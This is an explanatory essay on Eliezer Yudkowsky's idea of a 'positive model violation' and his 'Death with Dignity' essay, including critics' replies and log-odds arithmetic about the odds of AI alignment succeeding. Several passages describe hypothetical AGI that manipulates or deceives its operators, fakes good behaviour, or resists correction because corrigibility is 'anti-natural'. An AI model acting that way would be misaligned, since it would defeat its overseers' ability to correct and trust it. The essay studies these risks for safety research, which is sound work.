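# Positive model violation: Yudkowsky on preparing for helpful surprises about AI

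## What Yudkowsky said in 2021 and how readers took it

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "positive model violation" in 2021, in the debate over whether humanity can survive advanced artificial intelligence. He meant an event that would prove his pessimistic picture wrong in a way that makes success easier. Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, has warned about such AI since the early 2000s. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. MIRI has mainly worked on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its builders intend, or at least not harm people. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising research ideas himself. He advised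 people to prepare for a helpful surprise that nobody could yet describe.

He gave this advice in a chat room in early September 2021, where a group of people he had invited questioned him anonymously. The understanding was that neither he nor MIRI would learn who had written what. MIRI (2021) published an edited transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, on 11 November, and replies soon appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. The transcript opens with a note by Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, who put the odds of AGI by 2070 at about 85 percent. An invitee then asked how Yudkowsky would reassign the researchers within the group's reach if he could dictate their work. He answered that he didn't know. He thought the position looked grim, and wrote, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone." People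 could hope for a "miracle" that contradicted some part of his background model, and they could prepare for one. Preparing probably meant doing better on the mainline, the course of events he considered most likely, because that would also leave a group better placed to use a miracle if one came. He described this as dying with more dignity, a phrase he made into a measure of progress the following April.

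### Why no plan looked winnable

Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to grow more capable whenever its owners gave it more computing power, and he expected a long period in which nobody had aligned it well enough to do that safely. A careful group could choose not to add computing power, but he thought somebody else would have an AGI within three months to two years, and that eventually one of these groups would add it even if others held back. In the order he sketched, the AI company DeepMind would get there first and another laboratory would follow a year later. If that laboratory was Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back too. After two years, AGI would reach Facebook's AI researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing the code from one another.

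To survive, the careful group has to use its lead to stop the others, which takes a very capable system. Yudkowsky's usual example was an AGI that designs nanosystems, or molecular-scale machinery. Humans could vet a weaker system, such as his example of one that draws cats, but it couldn't stop anybody. A system that designs nanosystems might, but no human can read a DNA sequence and foresee everything the resulting proteins will do. So the builders need reasons to trust the system before they act on its designs.

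Yudkowsky did not believe that training, the obvious source of such trust, could provide it. He gave the example of a young AGI that is trained to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts and then scaled up. The larger system would probably work out the right answer from the rest of arithmetic, because general skill carries over to new cases better than a patch like this one does. He expected a trained aversion to manipulating people to fail in the same way. The system's planning ability would carry over to situations far outside its training but the aversion would not, and its builders could not retrain it after a mistake that killed them. One invitee replied that this depends on how deep the patch goes. The invitee argued that a system useful on really hard problems would need good behaviour built in from the start, and that signs of trouble would show up early. They disagreed about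 how training generalises, and much of the pessimism rests on that question. In 2021 neither could point to a system powerful enough to settle it.

Another invitee said the story sounded like a coordination failure, in that humanity cannot agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was technical relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination. The invitee's view has some merit. The story's conclusion follows only if aligning an AGI takes longer than the lead over rivals lasts, and one could address that by speeding up alignment or by lengthening the lead.

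Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later gave a more exact version of Yudkowsky's estimate of how much extra time a responsible project would need. A project that hurries where it can, while keeping its chance of success above 25 percent, would need 50 percent more time than one that cuts every corner, or two more years, whichever is less. With a three-month lead that is usually hopeless, but a two-year lead is enough if somebody knows how to do the work. Yudkowsky thought nobody did, and that even a builder with two years and no leaks was "waiting on a miracle for alignment to be possible at all".

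Yudkowsky also did not expect more effort of the existing kind to supply the missing method. He said that researchers pick projects they know will succeed and yield a paper, which rules out the real research from the start. He thought more money would buy more of the same. He made exceptions for a few people, including Paul Christiano, whose foundational ideas he considered wrong but real. He thought something might go right with another ten people like Christiano.

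### Preparing for a surprise nobody can name

In its summary of the conversation, MIRI explained that Yudkowsky suggested things that would help in many different scenarios, because no specific miracle that could lead to success seemed likely enough to be worth focusing on. It listed three: the capacity to run large closed experiments on alignment, more secrecy in AI research generally, and more exceptional researchers who might produce new ideas.

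Suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty possible discoveries that would each make alignment feasible, that each has a 1 percent chance of arriving in time, and that no two can happen together. Preparing for one of them has a 1 percent chance of being useful, while building something all twenty would require has a 20 percent chance. This reasoning works only if the twenty share a requirement, and Yudkowsky thought he knew of one.

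Yudkowsky said he had a few "stupid ideas" to try in machine learning. Testing them would take sizeable projects staffed by trustworthy people who kept the results to themselves, and as far as he could see, no organisation could run such projects. He thought that exploiting a positive model violation would plausibly also require the ability to run such projects, so he wanted to build that ability immediately, though he was not sure how.

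The reason to stop publishing at once, even though nobody knows what the discovery will be, is that a miracle for alignment would take time to apply. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that makes an AGI safe but takes eighteen months to apply. If the laboratory has been publishing its other work, a rival needs perhaps three more months to build an AGI without the method, and the discovery is worthless. Waiting to stop publishing until AGI is plainly near does not help, because almost all of the prerequisites are public by then.

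Yudkowsky described the time remaining before AGI as a common resource that researchers burn for status. An unannounced internal result uses up little of it. A public demonstration uses up more, followed by a paper explaining the method, then the code, then the trained AI model, and the researcher gains more prestige at each stage. He thought it unrealistic to ask everyone to act against these incentives. He wanted DeepMind to let people keep discoveries within small closed groups and still win promotion, perhaps reporting only to Demis Hassabis, the company's head. He thought company-wide secrecy would not be enough, because if 150 employees know an idea, one of them will talk about it over a beer. At Anthropic, he would have liked to work with five particular people on a project closed to everyone else. An invitee thought this quite achievable, since five trustworthy people should not be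 hard to find, money buys computing power, and the big laboratories already kept some of their work private.

Lsusr, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer who works in machine learning, objected in *Re: Attempted Gears Analysis of AGI Intervention Discussion With Eliezer* (2021) that closing a project hides who is making progress, so leadership and money go to skilled politicians instead of the best scientists. Lsusr regarded open dialogue as a public good. The objection seems serious for anyone waiting for an unexpected discovery, which may well come from someone outside the closed projects who builds on results that insiders chose to publish. Closing projects lowers the chance of a discovery but raises the chance of using it, and Yudkowsky did not estimate the net effect.

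### A surprise and a broken model

The word "miracle" caused trouble almost immediately, because in ordinary speech it means something with almost no chance of happening. Yudkowsky had used it interchangeably with "positive model violation", and MIRI later described it as hyperbole. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote out the world view behind the transcript as a numbered list of claims, he consulted Bensinger, who suggested "surprising positive development" instead. Bensinger explained that "miracle" had been meant to convey surprise, not a negligible probability.

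A commenter on Mowshowitz's list thought the replacement lost the distinction between a surprise and a model violation. Winning a million dollars with a lottery ticket is a surprising development, but winning it without buying a ticket is also a model violation, because lotteries don't work that way. Similarly, it is surprising if lightning from the sky strikes one's enemy, but lightning from a magic wand casts doubt on one's theory of lightning.

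The commenter then said that, in AI, it would be a surprising development if many researchers independently switched to safety work. A model violation would be finding that corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or shut it off, comes naturally to AI systems. Yudkowsky had told the invitees that corrigibility is "anti-natural", at odds with the coherent pursuit of any goal.

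A positive model violation, then, is an event that shows one's model to be wrong in a way that makes success easier. An unlikely event that the model allowed for all along does not qualify. The distinction matters for probabilities, because a model cannot supply the odds of its own failure. Anyone who wants the overall chance of success has to add two products:

P(success) = P(model right) × P(success if right) + P(model wrong) × P(success if wrong)

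Someone might be 90 percent sure of a model in which success has a 1 percent chance, and think success has a 30 percent chance if the model is wrong. (The figures are illustrative; Yudkowsky gave none.) The overall chance of success is then 3.9 percent, and 3 of those 3.9 points come from the possibility that the model is wrong. A person can therefore expect a grim model to be right and still think that most of the remaining hope lies in its being wrong.

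The commenter observed that our models of lotteries and lightning are robust, whereas models of AI, intelligence and politics are presumably much weaker, so we should expect some violations, "positive and negative". Yudkowsky described one surprise that might be both. In the *Discussion*, he said he was very unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise. He had once argued that fast gains in capability would require an AI that rewrites itself, but simple designs were now improving quickly just from more computing power. He also saw a possible benefit in this. If a system can reach interesting levels without rewriting itself, the world might spend a while with AGI that is not yet superintelligent. He was not sure that this would help anything.

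Mowshowitz's list also contains a claim stronger than anything in Yudkowsky's answers. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, every scenario in which humanity wins depends on a surprising technical development, and every plan worth having should assume that one is possible. The first half matches MIRI's summary that success would require a positive model violation. The second half sets a requirement for all plans, whereas Yudkowsky had told the invitees only that they could hope for a miracle and try to prepare for it. But even in Mowshowitz's version, planners only have to assume that some surprise is possible, not plan as if a particular one were coming.

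### The first replies

Mowshowitz agreed, on his own understanding of the matter, with 37 of the 42 claims he extracted. He was unsure of three others for the same reason, that AGI might not come from anything like existing methods, and he would have bet against Soares's figure at odds of 80 percent. He lacked the knowledge to judge the claim about nanotechnology. The remaining claim was that no AI weak enough to be safe could be strong enough to save the world. Mowshowitz knew of no proposal that would refute it but said he remained instinctively hopeful, so one of Yudkowsky's most sympathetic readers already allowed for a surprise on this point. His agreement is not much of an independent check, though, because he said he had shared most of the picture before he read the transcript.

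Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who posts as evhub, denied that the field was waiting for a miracle. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (2021) was also pessimistic about humanity's chances, but he thought he could see a path with no fundamental obstacle to aligning "prosaic" AI, meaning AI built with present-day machine learning. Researchers would first describe a natural class of AI systems that can do powerful work and never have a reason to deceive. His candidate was the myopic agent, which cares only about its next action and not about the long-term consequences. Researchers would then develop tools for checking whether a system belongs to the class, steer training into the class before the system is capable of deception, and use a training procedure that never leads out of it. Ordinary testing could catch the remaining faults, because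 a system with no reason to deceive would not fake good behaviour. If the leading laboratory adopted the method, others would copy it, and the resulting systems could help deal with any that did not.

Yudkowsky compared the first step to belling the cat, the fable in which the mice agree that the cat should wear a bell but none of them can hang it. He argued that designing a nanosystem means choosing effects that unfold over hours and days, so something in the process must reason about that timescale, even if the individual parts look only a short way ahead.

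Hubinger replied that he meant the system's goal would be myopic, not its reasoning. The system could think far ahead, but only to produce the output that some slow and trustworthy process would have produced, such as a human adviser able to consult endless copies of the same arrangement. Another commenter, dxu, defended what he understood to be Yudkowsky's position. He argued that an imitation good enough to plan like the original will deceive whenever the original would, and that one too crude to deceive will be too crude to be useful. Hubinger answered that the system could imitate something that would not deceive. He conceded that his adviser was probably not capable enough, but thought that stronger targets would be easy to find. He did not produce one that satisfied his critics. Hubinger expected this first step to be among the easiest, while Yudkowsky thought it contained the whole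 problem. Success at it would therefore have been a positive model violation for Yudkowsky, but only what Hubinger expected from a good year's research.

Hubinger and Yudkowsky were closer on strategy than this suggests. Hubinger agreed that people who are losing should "play for variance", which means choosing approaches that will probably fail but have a small chance of succeeding very well. Unlike Yudkowsky, he was prepared to name the approach he was betting on.

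Lsusr also rejected the premise, but for a different reason. Lsusr expected AGI designs to be "quirky and diverse", with some hard to control and others hard to turn into anything that tries to reshape the world. Lsusr saw so many possible futures, and had so little confidence in any of them, that every one would be surprising, and did not think survival required a helpful surprise. Lsusr thought the greater danger was a person deliberately telling an AI to take over. Most of this argument rests on predictions about machines that did not exist, including that systems like GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, would run out of data and computing power before they reached AGI. But Lsusr's point about surprise does show a weakness in the vocabulary. The terms "surprising positive development" and "model violation" are useful only to readers who already have a confident forecast or a settled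 model.

Grant Demaree (2021), in *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, set aside the argument about Yudkowsky's model and asked what policies to pursue if he was right. Demaree guessed that the world spent $100 million a year on alignment research and assumed that progress grows with the square root of spending. Spending twenty times as much would then produce about 4.5 times the progress, so five years would accomplish what otherwise took 22. He also wanted to delay AGI by persuading OpenAI and other leading researchers, by using American export controls and public opinion, and, as a last resort, by imposing sanctions or using force, as states do to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Demaree has since added a notice that he no longer endorses the piece, which predates ChatGPT.

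The funding proposal does not really take the model as given. Yudkowsky had said that more money mostly produces more low-quality work, but under a square-root law more money reliably produces progress. The proposals for delay fit the model better, because a short lead is one of the two things that doom the careful group.

One reader told Demaree that unsolved problems always look impossible, and that ten years earlier he would have given SpaceX's Starship rocket a 2 percent chance of existing. Demaree answered that engineers had always known such a rocket could work in theory. He suggested that a closer comparison for alignment might be someone proving within the year that P = NP (that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve).

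Yudkowsky had also written that the world needed to know whether the grim model was true, and he took its being false to mean that alignment efforts were "likely to work". A commenter called this a false dichotomy, because even if alignment needs no miracle, the efforts could still fail for ordinary reasons, as civilisation has failed to prevent many disasters it had the means to prevent. The commenter seems clearly correct. Refuting the claim that success requires a positive model violation would remove one reason for despair, but people would still need to do the alignment work.

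In December, Bensinger (2021) returned to the question of tone in *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment*. He basically agreed with Yudkowsky's picture but objected to readers who took "very dire" to mean "hopeless" and concluded that they should give up. He posted a list of reasons for hope that he had written for friends in 2018. He pointed out that calling a technical problem hopeless means claiming that no clever solution exists anywhere, and that a single success would refute that claim, however many attempts had failed. He added that few people had worked on alignment for long, and that a team that got a few specific things right could use its AGI to help with the rest, even if everyone else was behaving badly.

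These are reasons to distrust a confident forecast of failure, but they do not make success likely. Bensinger warned that the list was one-sided, said he had grown somewhat more pessimistic since writing it, and noted that he would now remove an item about Yudkowsky and Soares feeling good about MIRI's research.

A commenter defended the readers who had heard "hopeless". At his most encouraging, in his preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky had written "Maybe the horse will sing." In the old story this refers to, a condemned man wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, reasoning that a lot can happen in a year. The commenter noted that horses cannot sing. The commenter also argued that everybody knows people are fallible, so adding "but maybe my model is wrong" after calling the situation hopeless tells us nothing new.

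Calling the situation "hopeless" and calling it hopeless barring a helpful error may report the same probability, but they differ as advice. Someone who accepts "hopeless" has no reason to recruit five trustworthy people and work behind closed doors, but someone who takes the possibility of error seriously does, as long as the chance of a helpful error is large enough to justify the effort. Yudkowsky gave no estimate of that chance in the chat.

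## The argument of "Death with Dignity" (April 2022)

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky took up his remark about dying with more dignity in the LessWrong essay "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since he thought survival was out of reach, he argued that people should help humanity die with "slightly more dignity". In most of the essay, he answers questions from an imagined reader.

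The April Fool's Day date left readers unsure how much of this he meant. In a clarifying comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed, Bensinger identified two jokes. One was the title, because believing that the odds are bad is not a strategy. The other was a reply near the end, where the imagined reader asks whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later. The rest stated his actual views. Bensinger denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, or that its researchers all thought success extremely unlikely. In a survey he had run a year earlier, five of them put the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent.

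Yudkowsky's first example of dignity concerns Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Yudkowsky thought that, at best, this work would let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Nobody would know how to build one that wouldn't deceive them, rivals would be close behind, and the managers would go ahead anyway. Everyone would still die, but Yudkowsky considered this more dignified than if nobody had looked inside the system.

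The example also shows how the essay develops the 2021 remark. Suppose Yudkowsky is wrong, and a system caught planning to deceive turns out to be fairly easy to correct. A laboratory could then save itself only if it had developed the tools to detect the plan, because otherwise it would not know that anything needed correcting. Yudkowsky wrote that if his model is wrong in a helpful way, humanity's ability to use that last hope will depend greatly on how much dignity it was set to die with.

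He then told readers not to get their hearts set on this. In 2021 dignity had been a way to be ready for a miracle, and now he also wanted people to make it their emotional goal, because they could attain it. A reader's summary, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds*, describes this as a change of goals. Someone who wants humanity to survive may stop working if they believe that nothing they do can make survival likely, but they still have a reason to continue if their goal is for their own actions to raise the log odds of survival.

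### Dignity as log odds

Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p* divided by the chance of failure, and the log odds are

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Log-odds in base 2 are measured in bits, and each added bit doubles the odds. athowes (2021) explains in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* that this scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one, where a small difference can matter more than it seems.

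Suppose that humanity has a 0.1 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 999. One bit makes the odds 2 to 999, which is still only a 0.2 percent chance. Five bits bring the chance to about 3 percent. Ten bits multiply the odds by 1,024, and odds of 1,024 to 999 are a chance of about 51 percent. The tenth bit adds 17 percentage points and the first adds a tenth of a point, but each doubles the odds. (The figures are illustrative. Yudkowsky expected only a handful of projects, worth a few bits between them, and a good deal of bad news in the meantime.)

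He had a picture in mind that he called the logistic success curve, a phrase already in the title of an earlier dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The curve is S-shaped. Near the bottom, a great deal of progress hardly changes the chance of success, while in the middle the same progress changes it a lot. Plotted in log odds, the curve becomes a straight line. One commenter gave a simple model in which this is exactly true. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold *t*, and that the quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean *m* and spread *s*. Then

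ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = (*m* − *t*) / *s*

Each improvement in *m* adds the same amount of log odds, however far away the threshold is. Nobody has shown that alignment research follows this distribution, but the model explains why a pessimist might count bits instead of percentage points.

Paul Christiano disagreed with most of the essay's empirical claims but liked measuring progress in log odds. He imagined a major research success that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20 percent to 10, and Yudkowsky's from 99 percent to 98. These drops differ greatly in percentage points but are similar in log odds, at 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky. The two therefore nearly agree about how much the work helps, though they disagree about how much more progress is needed. Even Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the log odds goal for the sake of argument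 and objected only to the mindset.

The measure can still mislead. A commenter compared a flat 0.5 percent chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1 percent and 1 percent. The coin toss is better because it gives a 0.55 percent chance overall. But somebody who averages the log odds of its two outcomes will rate it the same as a flat 0.32 percent chance and choose the worse option.

Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to gambling. A gambler who expects to make many more bets should not stake everything on a 51 percent chance of doubling the money, because after ten such bets the chance of having any money left is about one in 800. It is better to stake a fraction each time and try to grow the total by a fraction. Similarly, he wrote, people near the bottom of the curve should try to increase their log odds of survival in the short term, while their long-term aim remains the plain probability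 of survival.

This matters a good deal for positive model violations, as another commenter noticed. Someone might be 90 percent sure of a model in which survival has a 0.1 percent chance, and think the chance is 30 percent if the model is wrong. Suppose one project would add a bit only if the model is right, and a second would add a bit only if it is wrong. Averaging the bits favours the first project by nine to one. But the first raises the overall chance of survival from 3.09 percent to 3.18 percent, while the second raises it to about 4.7 percent. A pessimist who cares about survival should therefore work out the overall chance first and then convert it into log odds, which also gives the second project far more dignity.

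### What "0%" meant

Yudkowsky's definition of dignity requires humanity's chances to be above zero. It uses log odds, which are not finite when the chance is exactly zero, and doubling zero leaves it at zero, so no project could earn any dignity. Some readers nevertheless took him literally when he wrote that doubling humanity's chances would take them only "from 0% to 0%".

That left open how small a number Yudkowsky had in mind, and the essay gives no figure. One reader could not tell whether it was 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Another thought he meant a probability that rounds to zero. Bensinger understood him to mean a chance so low that it is hard to say exactly how low, and low enough that a lot of progress would still leave it in single digits. When a reader suggested some numbers, Bensinger said that one in a billion was far too low, and that he would not believe Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky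 gave that number. One in 100,000 was much lower than Bensinger's own estimate, but it did not make him think there had been a misunderstanding.

Reaching even odds takes about 10 bits from a 0.1 percent chance, 17 from one in 100,000 and 30 from one in a billion. A few good projects and one helpful surprise might supply 10 bits, but could hardly supply 30. The starting chance also affects whether the work is worth doing. One commenter thought tiny chances of enormous benefits should not govern decisions, and put the limit for a problem like alignment at around one in 1,000. Bensinger agreed that there was some point at which people should give up on the long-term future, but did not think they could realistically reach it.

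### Against conditioning on a hope

The imagined reader next proposes a clever scheme for saving the world. There are strong arguments that it will fail, but the reader suggests acting as if it will work, since everyone is dead anyway if those arguments are right. The reader defends this by appealing to expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability. On this reasoning, if humanity survives only where the scheme works, only those cases should count in the decision.

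Yudkowsky rejects the premise that these are the only cases in which humanity survives. He thinks the surviving worlds are mostly ones where people kept working on the problem as they saw it until their model turned out to be wrong in a way that helped them, and then had the resources and sanity to take advantage of it. He writes that positive model violations do happen, but that the specific one someone needs is much less likely to happen than at least one of the many possible violations. Someone who assumes they will get the one they need has not prepared for any of the others.

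Yudkowsky next argues that people rarely stop at one favourable assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume that it isn't. If a plan needs three independent assumptions, each with a 10 percent chance of being true, there is only a 0.1 percent chance that all three hold. He adds that people who reason this way usually don't keep count of their assumptions. If there were a sound argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, he writes, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever".

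The arithmetic is right if the assumptions are independent, but hopes about AI may well be correlated. If the first has a 10 percent chance of being true, and each of the other two has a 50 percent chance when the first is true, the probability that all three hold is 2.5 percent. That is still low, but it is 25 times higher than if they were independent. The calculation also doesn't show that one is the correct number of bets, so Yudkowsky's limit works better as a discipline for people who would otherwise lose count.

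He also thinks that plans in this field look much better at first than they are, because he expects the field to be like rocketry or computer security, only worse. He would give a plan that looked certain to work in theory, even to him, perhaps a 50 percent chance in practice, and a plan that looked 40 percent likely no chance. He gives no data for this rule of thumb. It also applies to plans that a well-prepared group makes after a surprise arrives, so it is a reason for modesty about all plans, not just those that start from a hope.

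Finally, he argues that desperate schemes usually do harm, because their inventors have got used to dismissing objections and because the schemes take people and money away from work on the problem as it appears. A commenter gave the example of starting a world war because it might leave a 2 percent chance of aligning AI, which is the sort of plan people invent when they feel there has to be one. The commenter contrasted this with electing a president who reasons well, which would not solve alignment but would make a warning like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb more likely to succeed, whatever the warning said.

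Bensinger's version of the advice is less strict. He would put most effort into ideas that already seem likely to work, or that would help in many scenarios. Failing that, an idea should depend on only one miracle, and that miracle should be unusually likely. He also recommended thinking in advance about which miracles are relatively plausible, what early evidence of each would look like, and how to respond. A person can do all of this while keeping an honest estimate of each miracle's probability. The mistake Yudkowsky describes is to forget that probability and plan as though the miracle were certain.

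### Whether surprises are mostly bad

Yudkowsky does not expect any errors in his model to make things easier as often as harder. He writes that when an engineer is fundamentally wrong about rocketry, the rocket does not usually fly perfectly on half the fuel, but explodes even earlier than the engineer feared, for a reason nobody foresaw. He thinks helpful surprises do not outnumber harmful ones, and he expects a run of bad news about AI.

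But he also describes himself as a Bayesian "who doesn't update in a predictable direction". A Bayesian treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. If he expects bad news, it seems he should lower his estimate now instead of waiting for it.

The two claims are compatible, given a careful reading of the second. As Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, explains, a rational forecast only has to equal the average of the forecasts one expects to hold later. The rule places no other limit on how those later forecasts are spread out. Suppose that the chance of survival is 1 percent today, and that there is a 2 percent chance of news that will raise it to 30 percent. To keep the average at 1 percent, the other 98 percent of cases must lower it to about 0.4 percent:

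0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

These figures are also illustrations. Someone in this position should expect to become more pessimistic, and 49 times out of 50 they will. They still have no reason to lower the estimate today, because the rare good news would raise it enough to offset the frequent bad news. The direction of the next update can be predictable as long as the average update is zero. Yudkowsky makes much the same point in passing when he says that good Bayesians had already allowed for the bad news to come, without knowing what it would be.

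This pattern is natural for an estimate that starts near zero. From 1 percent, the worst possible news can lower the estimate by only one percentage point, while good news can raise it by dozens. If the good surprises are large, they have to be rare. However, this arithmetic does not show that AI is like rocketry. Someone who started at 50 percent could expect good and bad surprises of equal size and frequency without inconsistency, so Yudkowsky's claim about the balance of surprises still depends on how well his comparison fits.

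The averaging rule is also a useful check on other people's estimates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people who become much more worried about AI each time a company releases a better system. That makes sense if they didn't expect AI to improve so much so soon, but if they did, most of the worry should have come earlier. Similarly, a pessimist whose estimated chance of a good outcome keeps falling, without ever jumping up, may have been unlucky, but the longer this continues, the more likely it is that the original estimate was too high.

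The example again shows why log odds are the wrong thing to average. The good news would add 5.4 bits and the bad news would subtract 1.3, so on average the person loses more than a bit by finding out, even though the average chance of survival stays the same. Anyone trying to maximise expected bits would prefer not to know, which would be a poor policy for people waiting for a surprise, since they need to notice it when it comes.

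### Lies, panic and unethical schemes

Yudkowsky applies the same test to behavior, asking what position a group would be in if an unexpected hope appeared. He argues against panic because screaming in the streets teaches the public to associate the belief that AI is dangerous with people who cannot control themselves, so fewer people will listen when there is something useful to do.

Yudkowsky spends longer on lying. The imagined reader suggests telling everybody that things are fine, which would keep them calm and bring in resources from overly hopeful supporters. Yudkowsky replies that when a real opportunity appears, the liars will need others to see the situation as it is and act together, but nobody will have a reason to believe them. He also doubts that people who deceive others this way will have stayed honest with themselves.

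One commenter thought Yudkowsky had overstated this, arguing that a person known to be mostly truthful still conveys information, and that people often fail to notice lies anyway. Another compared Yudkowsky's position to that of a death row prisoner who is asked whether he is innocent. Once people know that someone will lie when enough is at stake, they can't trust that person in those cases, which include nearly everything for those trying to save the world. This reply is persuasive about lies that are discovered, but it doesn't show that every lie would be. Yudkowsky's confidence on this point rests on his judgment of how such things usually turn out.

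His case against unethical schemes depends even more on judgment. His example is robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people who reason from consequences see that robbers get caught, that banks become costlier to run, and that the cause loses its good name. Others count only the money that reaches the poor, and he would rather they stopped using expected utility and relied on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He says that no extreme and unethical act would really save the world, and that desperation can easily make a bad idea look good. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes, though he allows that there might be something to argue about if such an act would work.

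A reader tested this in the comments by proposing widespread propaganda to stop research on more capable AI, halt the supply of advanced chips and even push computing back a few years. The purpose was to give alignment research more time in which a miracle could happen, which is close to Yudkowsky's own aim. Yudkowsky asked how likely the plan was to work and the world to then survive, and the reader conceded that the odds were low. Yudkowsky replied that the plan was to do the bad thing and almost certainly die anyway, while damaging the reputation of the people who were gathering resources and watching for the first signs of a positive miracle. His objection would be weaker against a scheme with better odds, or one whose organizers nobody could connect to the rest of the field.

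Yudkowsky does not think the fear of panic justifies silence. He had tried for a while to avoid alarming people, and it had not worked particularly well. He believes that in the most likely worlds where humanity survives, it does so partly because people talked openly, even at the risk that some listeners would do something foolish.

A commenter argued that the essay failed its own standard of honesty, because if Yudkowsky really thought the situation was this desperate, he was lying when he told readers that the essay was only a preview of what he might have to say later. Yudkowsky answered that a lie is meant to deceive, and that a plainly false statement on April Fools' Day deceives nobody. But several readers could not tell whether he meant it, and Bensinger later said the line was a mistake because it sounded too plausible.

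## Replies to "Death with Dignity" and the case for backing particular hopes

Most of the important replies disputed Yudkowsky's advice rather than his odds. Some readers thought people who aimed for dignity would stop trying to survive. Others asked whether people in a bad position should prepare for surprises in general, or pick a particular hope and work for it. The slogan "play to your outs" appeared in both arguments, so they are easy to confuse, but a person can dislike the word "dignity" and still accept everything Yudkowsky said about preparing.

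### Whether dignity keeps people working

A reader who posts as AI_WAIFU wrote that, regardless of the odds or the best course of action, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU wanted a splendid future and would not fight nearly as hard for a lesser goal. Yudkowsky had told readers to count indirect consequences, but AI_WAIFU thought the essay's most likely indirect consequence was a lot of gloomy people getting nothing done.

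Another commenter answered with the story of someone who decides early in life to build a time machine. The stakes seem too high to give up, so the inventor carries on as evidence against the project mounts, when a saner plan would be to build flying cars. The story gives a good reason to revise one's plans, but it doesn't quite address AI_WAIFU's point, since AI_WAIFU had not said that the odds were better than Yudkowsky thought. Bensinger read AI_WAIFU's comment as a claim about psychology. He said he loved both the comment and the essay, and that each guarded against a different failure. Yudkowsky was worried about people losing sight of reality, and AI_WAIFU about people losing motivation. Bensinger advised trying several framings and keeping whichever one works, and he would not have recommended Yudkowsky's to everybody. Yudkowsky himself later doubted that his way of coping would work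 for others, and he introduces his account of it in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* by saying that he doesn't think it will help.

*MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* argues, on Yudkowsky's behalf, for changing the goal instead of simply hoping. It would be best to learn not to be discouraged by long odds, but few people manage that. People can talk themselves into hope, but beliefs are connected, so a false one leads to bad forecasts and silly decisions elsewhere. Adopting a substitute goal does less damage, provided that the best plan for it is also a good plan for the original.

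Yudkowsky defined dignity as the log odds of survival, which mostly meets that condition, but people hear the ordinary meaning of the word. When Ladish searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives.

The evidence on motivation is anecdotal. Ladish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan will fail. But one reader of the essay said it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment, because they saw they couldn't leave the job to experts. Nobody seems to have counted how many people reacted each way, and the anecdotes don't support much more than Bensinger's advice.

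One commenter on Ladish's post suggested alternating between the two framings. They had needed a period of mourning in 2017, but did not want to be in that mood hour by hour while working. Another preferred the dignity framing because a miracle would probably have to happen just as AGI is about to arrive, and the people in a position to use it should not be facing the prospect of death for the first time then. On this view, accepting the grim picture early helps people prepare for a surprise.

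### Playing to one's outs

Ladish took his alternative from *Magic: The Gathering*, a trading-card game. An "out" is a specific event that would let a losing player still win, such as drawing one particular card. A player who is far behind and only tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. It is better to work out which draws could still win and plan for one of them, even if it is unlikely.

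Ladish insisted that this was Yudkowsky's strategy under a more motivating name. He did not want anyone to assume that some clever scheme would work. The player in his analogy knows that most continuations lose but keeps looking for one that wins. Since there was no list of outs for AGI, he thought playing to them might mean spending most of one's time searching for alignment methods, exceptional researchers, and policies that would slow the race between laboratories.

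Yudkowsky's most useful argument was that any successful plan would probably need several things to go right, and that it was legitimate to pick one of them and work on it "even if you think it's quite unlikely" that the others will. He distinguished this from adopting a comfortable assumption, because the thing being worked on has to go right for humanity to survive.

Some invented figures show why he is right about this. Suppose survival requires a method for aligning AGI, a lead long enough to apply it, and managers willing to wait, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance. The chance of survival is then 0.1 percent. Research that doubles the chance of finding the method raises it to 0.2 percent, and the researcher doesn't have to believe anything false about the lead or the managers. A researcher on the same project who treated the other two conditions as certain would see a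 rise from 10 percent to 20. That is a gain of ten percentage points instead of a tenth of a point, and the researcher might accept risks that only the larger gain could justify.

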